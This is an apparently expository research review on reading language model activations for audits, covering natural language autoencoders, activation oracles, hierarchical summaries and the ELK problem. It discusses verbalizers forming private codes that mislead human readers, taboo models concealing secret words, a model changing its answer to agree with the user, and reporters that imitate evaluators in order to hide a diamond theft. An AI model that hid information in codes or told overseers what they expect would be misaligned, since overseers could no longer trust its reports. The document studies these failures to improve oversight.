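No one has a full list of what an activation in Qwen2.5-7B holds, so Dingeto also built a sandbox where the truth is known. The target models were small networks trained from scratch on 120,000 stories, each made by filling five slots in a template: a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The activation came from a point after the model had read the first three slots but before it had read the last two, so it could hold the name, place and object but not the activity or ending.

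The verbalizer filled in all five slots anyway. This is its description of the story about Mia:

| Slot | True story | Description | Drop in score when reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 |

The only true claim has almost no effect on the reconstruction, while three false ones affect it a good deal. The most important word is "paint", which can't describe an activity in the activation because the activation doesn't contain one, so the reconstructor must be using the word as a sign of something else.

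Dingeto ran the standard training five times, three times with these stories and twice with stories about a marketplace. Every run produced false wording that the reconstructor depended on. In the affected slots, the proportion of grounded claims was 0.30 to 0.80 higher than the proportion of true claims, so at least 30% of the claims there were both grounded and false.

To rule out near misses, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never trained on the verbalizer's output. A competent new reconstructor could still use the plain meaning of a word, but not a private code it had never learned. The proportion of grounded claims in the coded slots fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims remained grounded, so the drop was not due to a generally weaker reconstructor. Training the new reconstructor on sentences with different phrasing and word order gave almost the same result.

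### Absent, unstated or coded

These tests help diagnose why a particular fact is missing from a description. Suppose the parent's message said their child is allergic to peanuts, but a verbalizer reports shellfish. The activation may record only that there is a food allergy, leaving the verbalizer to guess the food. In that case, a linear probe for peanuts would also fail, and the fix would be to look at other activations or change what the target model stores.

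If the probe succeeds, the activation contains the fact, and the verbalizer may have failed to state it. This happened in the marketplace stories, where probes read some slots correctly 55–72% of the time, but the descriptions stated them correctly only 15–26% of the time. Better training of the verbalizer could in principle close this gap.

The encoder and decoder may also be using "shellfish" to mean peanuts. The original reconstructor would then depend on the word, but an independent one would not. The decoder still gets the information it needs, while a person reading the description is misled.

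### Rewarding better descriptions

Dingeto rewarded the verbalizer in the released Qwen system for grounded claims, but the audit found little change. The proportion of grounded claims went from 2.1% to 2.5% after further training on the verbalizer's best-scoring descriptions, and to 2.0% after reinforcement learning. Both methods increased the reward, but the verbalizer had mostly merged and rearranged its sentences, which changed the units that the reward counted. Choosing the most truthful of five descriptions also did little, reducing the proportion of false claims from 75% to 69%.

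Rewarding correct claims directly has worked better. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a short final stage of 50 steps to the training of an NLA for Qwen3-8B. Claude Opus 4.8 checked the NLA's claims against the text and several possible continuations, and rewarded those that were specific and correct. The accuracy of checkable claims improved substantially. The main drawback was that the NLA became less likely to report concepts that the researchers had added to the activations.

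This counts against Dingeto's broad conclusion that repairs don't help if they leave the target model unchanged. But Bazzani and Mossing's NLA also received information from several layers and earlier positions, so it may have had more facts to report. Their reward checks claims against the text rather than the activation, and they did not test whether the reward affects private codes.

The timing of the reward mattered. When Bazzani and Mossing applied it throughout training, the verbalizer avoided mistakes by becoming vague. For a text about a Korean language event that offered Cornell gift cards as a prize, the ordinary verbalizer wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola. The one rewarded for truth throughout training mentioned only an academic event in a "likely university setting", which is correct but gives an auditor less information.

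### Changing the activations

Dingeto also tried training the target model so that its activations moved closer to their own reconstructions. This destroyed information, even though it ought to have made the activations easier to describe. If the activation stores an allergy as $+a$ or $-a$ but its reconstruction always has 0 there, this training shrinks both values towards 0 and gradually erases the difference. In the sandbox, newly fitted probes lost access to the facts at every training strength Dingeto tried, while the target model still predicted text as well as before.

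A fixed probe is no better as a guide, because the target model's representation changes during training. Within 1,500 further steps, the accuracy of existing probes had fallen almost to chance. The model still represented the facts, and Dingeto restored the old probes' accuracy with an affine map fitted to about 7,000 pairs of old and new activations. Anyone who monitors a model during training would need to recalibrate their probes in this way.

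The repair that worked, RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors), trains the probes and the target model together. The researcher chooses some facts in advance and adds a linear predictor for each one to the layer of interest. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{LM}}(\theta) + w\,\mathcal L_{\phi}(h(\theta), y),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the target model's weights, $\phi$ for the predictors' weights, $h(\theta)$ for the activation and $y$ for the chosen facts. The first term is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly. The second is the penalty for failing to predict the chosen facts from the activation, and $w$ sets its importance. Because $y$ comes from the text rather than from a reconstruction, the model can't reduce this penalty by discarding the facts.

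In the sandbox, newly fitted probes then read the chosen facts with 100% accuracy in all five runs. New NLAs trained on these models produced descriptions with the correct facts almost every time, and no private codes appeared. For the story about Mia, the description now had the right name, place and object, and reversing any of them lowered the score by about 0.33. The training raised the model's loss by 0.001 nats per token, so the probability the model gives the correct next token falls by about 0.1% on average.

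It is less clear why the codes disappeared. Dingeto argues that they can't form because the predictors read the activation directly. The predictors do, but the new verbalizer and reconstructor still passed information through text and could have developed a code. More likely, the chosen facts had become such a large part of the activation that stating them correctly was the easiest way to rebuild it. Dingeto found that making even one slot readable prevented codes in all the slots, but did not identify the cause. That result comes from only one scenario with one random seed.

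### Partial success on a pretrained model

Dingeto next applied RECAP to Pythia-160M, a small language model already trained on real text. The chosen facts were whether each of 64 common words had appeared recently. Without RECAP, a new probe ranked a text containing a given word above one without it 77–80% of the time, where chance is 50%. With RECAP, this rose to 97–99%. RECAP increased the model's prediction loss by about 0.010 nats per token, too little to distinguish from zero over three runs. With 512 words, the increase was 0.14–0.20 nats, which lowers the average probability of the correct token by 13–18%.

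The text descriptions improved much less. A new verbalizer's claims about which words had appeared were true 44% of the time, compared with 6% for the same model without RECAP. A probe that found the same proportion of the words would have been right about 80% of the time. None of larger reconstructors, direct rewards for truth or training on negative examples closed this gap. Grounded but false claims also remained common. The share of claims that were grounded exceeded the share that were true by 33 percentage points, only slightly less than the 42 points without RECAP.

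Probes on the RECAP-trained model also continued to detect most false claims when Dingeto deliberately edited descriptions to deceive the reconstruction score.

RECAP's main limitation is that it covers only facts chosen in advance. Words outside the chosen set were no easier to read than before. A researcher who wanted to know about peanut allergies would have to think of them before training, and could then use a probe instead of a description. RECAP therefore loses the main advantage of an encoder that writes without being given a question.

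The facts must also remain part of training. When Dingeto trained the RECAP version of Pythia further without the predictors, most of the gain disappeared within 250 steps. Using the predictors at every tenth step preserved most of the gain. RECAP shows only that a fact is stored, not that the target model uses it. Replacing the relevant activation hardly affected the model's behaviour, so the readable copy could be separate from what the model computes with.

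### How strong is the evidence for private codes?

The sandbox shows that ordinary reconstruction training can produce a private code without any reward for hiding information. Paraphrase tests on released systems have found little sign of one. On the Qwen system that Dingeto audited, paraphrased descriptions kept 89% of their reconstruction score and those with synonyms substituted kept 83%, while masking the content words left 4%. Tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues and by Denamganaï support the same conclusion. Denamganaï had expected a substantial private dialect but found only a small effect, with an outside model's rewording doing slightly more damage than the verbalizer's own alternatives.

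Paraphrasing can't settle whether the encoder and decoder share a private code, because it would leave a code such as "market" for a forest intact. The grounding audit is more useful, since reversing a word that the decoder relies on as a code should lower the score. Reversing the coded words in the story about Mia lowered it by 0.10 to 0.14. In the released Qwen system, reversal lowered the score by more than 0.10 for only 1.6% of specific claims, including true ones, so strong codes that rest on a single claim seem to be rare there.

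A code spread across many claims could still escape the audit, because each claim would contribute very little. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* suggested that a pattern in consistently false descriptions might help the reconstructor in this way. An independent decoder would be a good test, but Dingeto used one only in the sandbox.

The sandbox also gives the encoder an unusually strong incentive to develop a code. With 20 names, 12 places, 12 objects, 8 activities and 8 endings, a description can hold at most 17.5 bits. The activity and ending account for 6 of those bits, but the activation contains neither fact, so the encoder can easily improve its score by using those slots to convey something else. A 150-token description has far more room, and its encoder can leave out subjects that the activation has no information about.

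The decoders also differ. In the released systems, the reconstructor starts as a copy of the target model's early layers, so the word "forest" already tends to produce an activation related to forests. The sandbox reconstructor was a separate language model that had to learn what the activations meant, which probably made it easier for words to take on arbitrary meanings. Dingeto used a similar reconstructor for Pythia-160M, and grounded falsehoods were also common there, even though the text was real. Without an independent decoder, however, we can't tell how many of these falsehoods were codes and how many were near misses.

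The released systems might still develop a code with enough training, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect and their garbled early runs suggest. But descriptions may become less useful well before then. When Bazzani and Mossing trained NLAs for 500 steps, reconstruction kept improving, but scores for identifying a book's historical period or the method behind a mathematical answer peaked early and then fell.

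One possible reason is that copying the input is an efficient way to rebuild an activation. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on just the last 12 tokens of the input, without any description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. An experimental verbalizer that received 12 neighbouring activations reached about 0.8, and its longest copied passage averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. Its scores on the auditing tests did not drop noticeably. Still, a quotation can help the decoder a great deal while giving the auditor only what the transcript already shows. Paraphrasing a description that quotes the input would lower its score even if it contained no code, so a longer training run would need regular checks with an independent decoder to tell copying from a private code.

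## From one activation to the whole state

An auditor rarely knows in advance which activation holds the fact that matters. In the parent's message, the activation at "daughter" can't reflect the peanut allergy, because the allergy is mentioned later, and later activations may not retain it. With fifteen tokens, the auditor can read a description of every one, but real transcripts are much longer.

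The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained on Claude write about 500 tokens per activation. Describing one layer's activations across a 10,000-token transcript would therefore take 5 million tokens, or 3.75 million words at 0.75 words per token. Reading them at 238 words a minute, a typical silent reading speed, would take about 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks. The NLAs released for open models average 130 tokens under their 150-token limit, which would reduce the reading time to 68 hours. Reading descriptions of that length for all 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B would take about 1,900 hours.

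Writing the descriptions is slow too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, which they say are common in audits of deployed models. Neighbouring descriptions also repeat each other, so most of them would teach the reader little. The obvious way to save time is to describe only a few tokens.

### Choosing which tokens to read

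Choosing tokens at random can miss the important passage, as it did on the blackmail test. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) looked for a better rule. Using the four open models with released NLAs, they generated a description for every token of every transcript, 4.7 million in all. A judge model then read each description without the transcript and answered a yes/no question, such as whether the description showed the model being deceptive.

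Two of their four datasets, OpenPromptInjection and Tensor Trust, contain attacks that try to replace the model's task with the attacker's. Liars' Bench contains honest and lying answers. The fourth consists of "taboo" models, which have learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. On Tensor Trust, the judge rated 68–86% of descriptions relevant, partly because a model obeying its legitimate instructions could also satisfy the question. On the other three, the figure ranged from about 1% to 30%, so choosing well could make a large difference.

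The researchers tried 13 measurements from the model's own computation, such as its uncertainty about the next token and the change from the previous activation. They also trained a simple ranker that used only the layout of the conversation, meaning who was speaking and where the token came in the transcript. This ranker beat the best single measurement in 12 of 14 combinations of model and dataset. Uncertainty was low for injected instructions, because they are fluent text that the model predicts easily, but high when a model was withholding a word, at the point where the word would go.

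On OpenPromptInjection, reading the 5% of tokens that the layout ranker scored highest found at least one relevant description in 99.5% as many transcripts as reading every token, compared with 76.1% for a random 5%. For the taboo models, the figures were 95.8% for the ranker and 59.4% for the random tokens. Both methods reached 100% on Tensor Trust. The ranker reached only 81.3% on Liars' Bench, where the evidence was spread over the whole conversation.

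Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise trusting claims that recur across tokens, so a single relevant description is weak evidence. When Torrielli and colleagues required three relevant descriptions, the layout ranker's success fell to 78.5% on OpenPromptInjection and 56.8% on the taboo models. Their judge also assessed only the descriptions' relevance, not their truth.

The savings may not carry over to long transcripts. The median transcript in each dataset had between 74 and 264 tokens, so 5% meant roughly 4 to 13 descriptions. For a 10,000-token transcript, 5% would be 500 descriptions, which would take about three and a half hours to read at 130 tokens each, or 13 hours at 500 tokens each. The ranker was also trained on labelled examples of the target threat, which appeared in a fixed part of the conversation in each dataset. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for wouldn't have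 such labels.

### Reading the state or rewriting the text

Torrielli and colleagues' results on the taboo models are also relevant to whether the descriptions come from the activations. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, describe a problem they call text inversion. A model that has learned to predict the words near an activation can answer many questions by recovering and paraphrasing those words. Its answer may be correct but contain only what the auditor could have read in the transcript.

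The taboo experiment used 12 fine-tuned models, three copies of each of the four base models. In each set of three, one copy concealed the word "moon", one "ship" and one "snow". The researchers applied each base model's NLA to its three copies without further training. The descriptions named the right secret word at 14–27% of tokens, although the word appeared in only 3 of 384 transcripts.

They then compared the copies on the same text, which was the user's message and the formatting around it. The descriptions named the copy's own word at 12–25% of these tokens and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. Rewriting identical text can't explain three different answers, so the words must have come from the activations.

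The descriptions were less accurate about why the word was there. In one example, the user asked for the secret word, and the three descriptions of the same token all mentioned educational or quiz-like material, about the moon, ships or snow. An auditor who kept seeing "moon" would have a useful clue, but the printed excerpts attribute the word to the document and don't mention that the model is hiding it. Fine-tuning a model around one word probably also leaves a stronger trace than an ordinary thought does.

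### The shortest summary that can answer any question

A person might want one document that summarises the whole state instead of scattered descriptions. The encoder would have to write it before knowing what the person will ask, as the encoder of a predictive concept decoder does for each token. Communication complexity, the study of how many bits people must exchange to solve a problem together, gives a lower limit on the document's length.

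The relevant problem is called INDEX. Alice has a list of $n$ yes/no facts, and Bob has a number $i$ and must say whether fact $i$ is true. Alice can send Bob one message, which she must write without knowing $i$. In this report, Alice is the encoder, the facts are what the state contains, and Bob is the decoder or the human reader.

Tim Roughgarden's lecture notes, *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015), state that the message must grow in proportion to $n$, even if Bob may sometimes be wrong. Ambainis, Nayak and colleagues (1998), in *Dense Quantum Coding and a Lower Bound for 1-way Quantum Automata*, prove a more exact version. If Bob must be right with probability at least $p$ whichever fact he needs, where $p$ is at least one half, the message needs at least $(1 - H(p))\,n$ bits. Here

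$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

is the uncertainty, in bits, about a yes/no answer that is right with probability $p$. If Bob may guess at random, $H(p)$ is 1 and Alice needn't send anything. If he must always be right, $H(p)$ is 0 and she has to send all $n$ bits.

The proof is short. Let $X_1, \ldots, X_n$ be the facts, independent of each other and each equally likely to be true or false. Let $M$ be Alice's message and $L$ its length in bits. Then

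$$L \;\ge\; I(X_1 \ldots X_n; M) \;\ge\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(X_i; M) \;\ge\; (1 - H(p))\,n.$$

The first inequality holds because a message of $L$ bits can't provide more than $L$ bits of information about anything.

For the second, imagine that Bob learns the facts one at a time. The information in $M$ about the whole list is the sum of what it adds about each fact, given the facts before it. Since the facts are independent, the earlier ones alone carry no information about $X_i$, and knowing them can't make $M$ less informative about $X_i$. Each term in the sum is therefore at least $I(X_i; M)$.

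The last inequality concerns a single fact. Before the message arrives, Bob's uncertainty about $X_i$ is one bit. Afterwards, he can state $X_i$ correctly with probability at least $p$, so by Fano's inequality his remaining uncertainty is at most $H(p)$. The message therefore removes at least $1 - H(p)$ bits of uncertainty about that fact, and the same holds for all $n$ facts.

At $p = 0.95$, $H(p)$ is about 0.286, so a million facts require about 714,000 bits. The proof doesn't restrict how Alice writes, so the limit holds even for private codes. Ambainis and colleagues also show that encodings nearly this short exist, so no one can raise the limit by much.

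An ideal code that conveyed one bit per character, roughly the information density of English prose, would produce a message of about 119,000 words, which would take around 8 hours to read. But the code would have to encode the facts in ways unrelated to the plain meaning of the words. A plain statement such as "The user's child is allergic to tree nuts" is eight words long, and a million statements of that length would take about 560 hours to read. Listing only the true facts would halve this time, provided the reader could treat every missing fact as false.

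The limit no longer applies if Bob can speak first. He can send Alice the number $i$ in about $\log_2 n$ bits, as described in Roughgarden's notes. For a million facts, the question takes about 20 bits and the answer takes one.

### Why a real state may need much less

The proof assumes that the facts are independent and that each is equally likely to be true or false. Neither holds in a real model state. A message about baking for a class makes many other facts likely, such as that the writer has children and wants a recipe. If a thousand independent facts determined the other 999,000, a message of a thousand bits would be enough. A fact that is nearly always false, such as that the message mentions peanuts, also carries far less than one bit on average.

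Once the weights are fixed, a language model's state can contain no more information than the transcript, because anyone with the weights could recreate the state by feeding in the same text. A 10,000-token transcript contains at most 172,000 bits at the maximum of 17.2 bits per token, and about 40,000 at the 4 bits per token assumed earlier for ordinary English. The state therefore can't hold a million independent facts, however many numbers it consists of. It can reveal facts that are missing from the text only if they are in the weights, as the taboo models' secret words are.

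A decoder that can run the target model can recompute the model's state from the transcript, so the transcript is already a sufficient summary for it. This may be why quoting the input helps an NLA's reconstructor so much. A person can't do this calculation, so a description is useful to them if it spells out things the model works out from the text. That may take many more words than the text itself.

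The INDEX lower bound therefore means that no encoder can write a short summary of every conceivable state and still let a decoder answer any question about that state. The bound doesn't set a minimum length for summaries of ordinary states. That length depends on how many independent facts the state contains and how many of them people might ask about, and nobody has measured either.

### Asking the question first

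One way around the limit is to give the question to the model that reads the activations, as Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) did in *LatentQA*. To create training data, they gave the target model an instruction followed by an ordinary message, such as "Be a pirate. What color is the sky?", and recorded its activations. OpenAI's o1-preview wrote questions and answers about the instruction. They then trained a copy of the target model to answer questions such as "What is the model's goal?" from the activations.

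The copy could have found the answer by recovering the instruction's words from the activations for those words. As an early defence against this text inversion, the researchers supplied only the activations for the ordinary message in many examples. The message came after the instruction, so its activations could still reflect it. On a test of identifying hidden instructions, the reader did 10.8 percentage points better than GPT-4, even though GPT-4 had both the user's message and the target model's reply.

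Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended the method with about a million training examples. An activation oracle receives a question together with one or more activations. For each activation, the question contains a placeholder token. If $\mathbf{h}$ is the oracle's own vector for the placeholder at an early layer and $\mathbf{v}$ is the activation from the target model, the oracle continues with

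$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \|\mathbf{h}\|\,\frac{\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{v}\|}.$$

The formula gives every added vector the same length as the oracle's own vector, so activations from different layers have a comparable scale. The training tasks included answering questions about hidden instructions, answering yes/no questions about texts, and predicting the words just before or after an activation.

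Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models with secrets, using activations from prompts that didn't contain the secrets. The oracle named a taboo model's secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. On a task where the target model followed a hidden, encoded instruction, it scored 59% against 52%. The oracles had never been trained on activations from a fine-tuned model.

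In each case, the oracle processes the activations and the person reads only a sentence or so. The person has less to read only if they know what to ask. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, a post that accompanied the paper, acknowledges that an oracle won't answer questions nobody thought of. An auditor who asked about all million facts would have to read about as much as before.

The person also has to trust that the answer came from the activations. Like a verbalizer, an oracle may draw a conclusion that the target model hasn't reached, such as that a user is Irish, in the post's example. The question makes this easier by revealing what kind of answer would be plausible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give more weight to an NLA's unprompted mention of Russian than to an oracle's "yes" when someone asks about Russian. They also found that simple rewording could shift an oracle's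 test scores by 10 percentage points.

### What the oracles answer when the text can't help

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda designed tests in which recovering nearby text would not reveal the answer, as detailed in their earlier blog post, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*. In one test, a model worked on complete problems and on versions missing a necessary figure, such as the length of a swimming pool. The researchers chose 54 neutral phrases that could appear in its reasoning in both cases, such as "That means we only need to", and gave the oracle the activations for the same phrase from each version.

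The oracle gave the same verdict on both versions in 53 of the 54 cases, and it never identified the missing information. The activations for those few words may not have contained the difference, in which case no reader could have found it. Another test partly addresses this possibility by comparing the oracle with a linear probe. In this test, the target model had changed its answer to agree with the user, then justified the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle separated these cases from ordinary ones with a score of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. The probe scored 0.77, but on the same examples used to fit it, so its real advantage is probably smaller.

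When a reasoning model wrote "Wait" and changed course, the oracle gave a correct and specific reason about 10% of the time. After the researchers removed cases that a language model could solve from the preceding text, about 5% remained. They then edited the earlier reasoning to give the model a different reason to change course, but kept the words at the tested point the same. Whenever the oracle updated its answer correctly, it was repeating a keyword from just before that point.

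An oracle can also answer from its own knowledge. Some Chinese models contain information about events such as the Tiananmen Square massacre but refuse to discuss them. An oracle built from such a model revealed censored information, but it did so more readily when given no activations. The researchers recommend repeating every test without activations to show how much of an answer can come from the question and the oracle's own knowledge.

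The oracles did better on other tasks. They detected a small artificial change to the activations, meant to make the model talk like a pirate, before it visibly affected the model's writing. Like the taboo results, this suggests that these readers have so far worked best when one strong influence runs through the activations, such as an added vector or a word the model has learned to conceal. There is much weaker evidence that they can report a passing conclusion or doubt.

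Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, improved the training conversations and supplied activations from more layers, but describe the gains in capability as marginal. About half of the answers that Jakkli and colleagues collected were too vague to check. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, also point out that an answer doesn't indicate how certain the oracle is. Sampling several answers and keeping only those that agree is a partial remedy, but an oracle that is guessing from the question may make the same guess every time.

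The model an oracle starts from also matters. In the post *Activation oracles significantly underperform*, oracles built from models that already had a planted quirk rarely identified the quirk. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that training an oracle on a secret-keeping model's activations can make it miss the concept it should report. This doesn't always happen, since the NLA in Anthropic's audit also started from the misaligned model and still helped expose that model's motive. But an auditor whose only copy of a model might already be misaligned can't assume the model has no problem just because the oracle reports none.

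### Summaries of summaries

Layered summaries keep the question-blind descriptions, but a person doesn't have to read them all. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that AI agents can search, cluster and summarise descriptions across many activations. Starting from 10,000 descriptions, an agent could summarise each group of ten, then each group of ten summaries, and so on until a single page remained. This would add only 1,111 texts. If every text is 375 words long and the reader can tell from each summary which text to open next, they can get from the top page to an original description by reading five texts, which takes about 8 minutes.

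This works well for a question about a specific part of the transcript, such as what the model was representing when it chose a recipe. The reader can follow the headings to that part, just as Bob can send Alice the number of the fact he needs. It works less well for an open question, such as whether anything in the state is worrying. The reader then has to choose which branches to open based on the top page, which the agent wrote without knowing what would worry the reader.

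INDEX shows how little a single page can guarantee. At 4 bits per token, a 500-token page holds 2,000 bits. If the state contained a million independent yes/no facts, someone with only that page could answer a question about a randomly chosen fact correctly at most about 53% of the time. Real facts are related, so a good page will do better by covering common themes, but it can easily lose a rare fact. If each level of summary had a 90% chance of keeping that fact, it would survive all four levels only 66% of the time.

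On Liars' Bench, only 1–2% of descriptions were relevant to deception. If they were spread evenly, most groups of ten would contain none, and a group that had one would usually have only one. Dropping isolated claims as probable confabulations is a sensible way for an agent to keep invented details out of a summary, but it can also remove the evidence an auditor needs.

A reader can check the top page for omissions by reading a random sample of the original descriptions. If 1% of them mention something that the top page omits, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of those descriptions. At 130 tokens each, the 300 descriptions take about two hours to read. The check is no use for a fact that appears in only one or two places.

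### A description too long for anyone to read

Another approach is to allow a description of any length and have AI assistants find the relevant parts. Paul Christiano proposed this in *Learning the prior* (2020), and Beth Barnes developed it in *Imitative Generalisation* (2021). Both wrote about how a model should learn from data, but the approach could also apply to a description of a model state.

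Suppose that every husky in a set of labelled photographs is standing on snow. A network trained on the labels may learn to recognise snow, and then fail to recognise a husky on grass. Christiano's alternative is to search for a description $Z$ that a person finds plausible and could use to label the photographs correctly. In simplified form, the best description maximises

$$\log P_H(Z) + \sum_j \log P_H(y_j \mid x_j, Z).$$

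Here $P_H(Z)$ is the probability the person assigns to the description $Z$ before seeing the data, and $P_H(y_j \mid x_j, Z)$ is the probability the person assigns to the correct label $y_j$ for photograph $x_j$ when using $Z$. "A husky is any dog on snow" and "a husky looks like a wolf" may fit the training photographs equally well, but a person would find the second far more plausible. The person then uses $Z$ to label some new photographs, and a model learns to imitate those labels. The model trains on the same kind of photographs it will be used on, so people can check its work by labelling a random sample themselves.

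For a difficult subject, $Z$ might be longer than an encyclopedia. The person would judge and use it with the help of AI assistants, which would find and explain the passages relevant to each question. For a model state, $Z$ could be the full collection of descriptions. INDEX does not prevent this, because $Z$ can be as long as necessary and the assistants receive the question before they choose what to show.

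The person has to trust that selection. If they ask whether the chatbot will suggest peanut butter cookies, an assistant might return a true passage about baking for a class and leave out the one about the allergy. One possible safeguard is a debate in which two assistants argue for opposite answers, because the one arguing for "no" has an incentive to point to the missing passage. Pointing to one passage in a million takes only about 20 bits, and the person has to read only that passage.

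This is harder when the answer depends on thousands of passages that each matter slightly. If the assistants disagree about a total, they can split it in half, find the half they disagree about, and repeat. After 20 splits they reach a single passage that the person can check. But not every question divides this neatly, and the honest assistant has to be able to tell which half contains the error.

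The person must also be able to judge whether $Z$ as a whole is plausible. The search selects for any description that leads to correct labels and seems believable, so $Z$ could contain persuasive falsehoods or passages that the assistants use as a private code. Assistants that help to assess $Z$ could miss these or have reason to hide them, and a person who sees only a few passages at a time is unlikely to notice them.

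Checking a random sample doesn't solve this, because it only compares the final model with the person who uses both $Z$ and the assistants. It can detect a poor imitation, but not a mistake that the model and the person both make. Somebody can find out the breed of a dog in a photograph, but there may be no independent answer to compare with for a model's unspoken plans. An error in $Z$ would then pass into the model's answers, and every check of this kind would miss it.

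## Two proposals tested against the worst case

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center have studied an extreme version of the problem of errors that no available check can catch. In this version, a model's state contains a fact that people can't observe, and training must still produce honest answers about it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) named this problem, which is often shortened to ELK. Two of the solutions others proposed use an encoder and a decoder, and the main objections to them concern private codes and false descriptions.

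### The diamond and the camera

Christiano and colleagues imagine a vault that holds a diamond. A camera films the room, and an AI system operates a complicated set of doors, traps and sensors. The system's central component is a predictor, which forecasts what the camera will show next, given the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. A search procedure runs many sequences through the predictor and picks one whose forecast looks good to a person.

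This search can find a plan that loses the diamond. If some sequence of actions puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera while a thief takes the real one, the forecast video looks perfect. More cameras would make the trick harder, but a sufficiently complicated plan might still make the video from every camera look right.

The predictor's state should still reflect the trick. Without information that the camera would be filming a picture, the predictor could not forecast what the camera would show after the picture fell down. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second trained part that reads the predictor's state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" A truthful "no" would be enough to reject the plan, even if nobody understood how the theft worked.

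The obvious way to train a reporter is to start with scenes that people can follow. A weak AI operates the vault, people watch the videos and answer questions about them, and the reporter learns to give the same answers. The developers then hope the reporter will also answer honestly about scenes that people can't follow.

Two different reporters would get a perfect score in this training. A direct translator converts the predictor's state into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond in that record and answers "in the vault", "in a thief's bag" or "out of the country". A human simulator extracts only the video and the actions from the predictor's state and answers with what a person would conclude from them. People judge the training scenes correctly, so both reporters give the same answers there. After a theft that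 leaves no visible trace, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

If people mislabel some of the training scenes, the human simulator actually does better, because it reproduces their mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues looked for penalties that would favour the direct translator. A penalty on complexity can do this when the predictor's concepts are close to ours, because the translator needs only a way to find each human concept in the predictor's state, while the human simulator has to include a whole model of human reasoning. Translation can get more complicated as the predictor's concepts become more remote from ours, for example if it represents the room as atoms or fields instead of solid objects. The size of the human simulator depends only on the human, so once the predictor's concepts are remote enough, the simulator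 is the simpler of the two and the penalty favours it.

Another idea is to penalise the reporter for reading results that the predictor computes late. The predictor computes the video last, and a human simulator needs the finished video, so the penalty might rule out a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample in which a thief tampers with the camera first and takes the diamond only if nobody will be able to tell. Once the tampering is complete, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the thief may or may not take it. A reporter trained to answer early could say "safe" at that point.

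### One coherent failure is enough

In these exchanges, a "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" describes a situation in which the method would produce a bad reporter. The situation must be logically consistent and physically possible, and Christiano and colleagues say that the method must work in it "regardless of how likely that is".

For instance, they often suppose that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a graph of variables linked by probabilities. They don't expect a real neural network to be this tidy, but they argue that an honest reporter is easy to describe in the tidy case, so a method that fails there probably hasn't dealt with the underlying problem.

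Two further rules prevent disputes over words and exclude impractical solutions. A reporter's failure counts only if the model understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer, and holds the information that shows the answer is wrong. This covers a missing diamond but excludes borderline cases of tampering. The method must also leave the predictor about as fast and accurate as it would be without the method, because developers might not use a safer system that predicted much worse than an ordinary one.

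Christiano and colleagues chose such a strict standard because they fear that a method suited to human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, with little warning. They also argue that researchers can work through many simple cases on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment. But a counterexample gives no estimate of how often a method would fail in practice. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

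### Why correct labels can't guarantee honesty

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalise the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* using causal influence diagrams. These are graphs whose nodes stand for facts about the world, an AI system's decisions and the score it receives. Arrows into a decision show what information the system has when it makes it. A fact is latent for the people asking the questions if they can't observe it directly. Their feedback can't depend directly on a latent fact.

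The definitions separate truthfulness from honesty. An answer about a fact $Y$ is truthful if it gives the actual value of $Y$. It is honest if it gives a value $y$ that the system considers at least as probable as any other, given its observations $o$:

$$\Pr\nolimits_A(Y=y \mid o) \;\ge\; \Pr\nolimits_A(Y=\hat y \mid o) \quad \text{for every } \hat y.$$

Here $\Pr_A$ stands for the system's own probabilities. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee who relies on a linesman who is 99% accurate. When the linesman gets an offside call wrong and the referee repeats it, the referee is honest but not truthful.

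They prove that the two properties coincide, under certain conditions, for a system that is capable enough and has enough information to work out the answer. Rewarding correct answers therefore seems a reasonable way to teach honesty, but the problem is how the system generalises from the training examples to new ones. Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty and makes no mistakes on the training examples. A system could learn to recognise faulty code or to predict the engineer's verdict. These two approaches would give different answers only on code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice.

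Friedl and colleagues use the term "evaluation simulator" for a system that predicts the evaluator's verdict, which extends the idea of a human simulator to any kind of evaluator. They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every system that is fully capable at the training task is an evaluation simulator. They also prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system.

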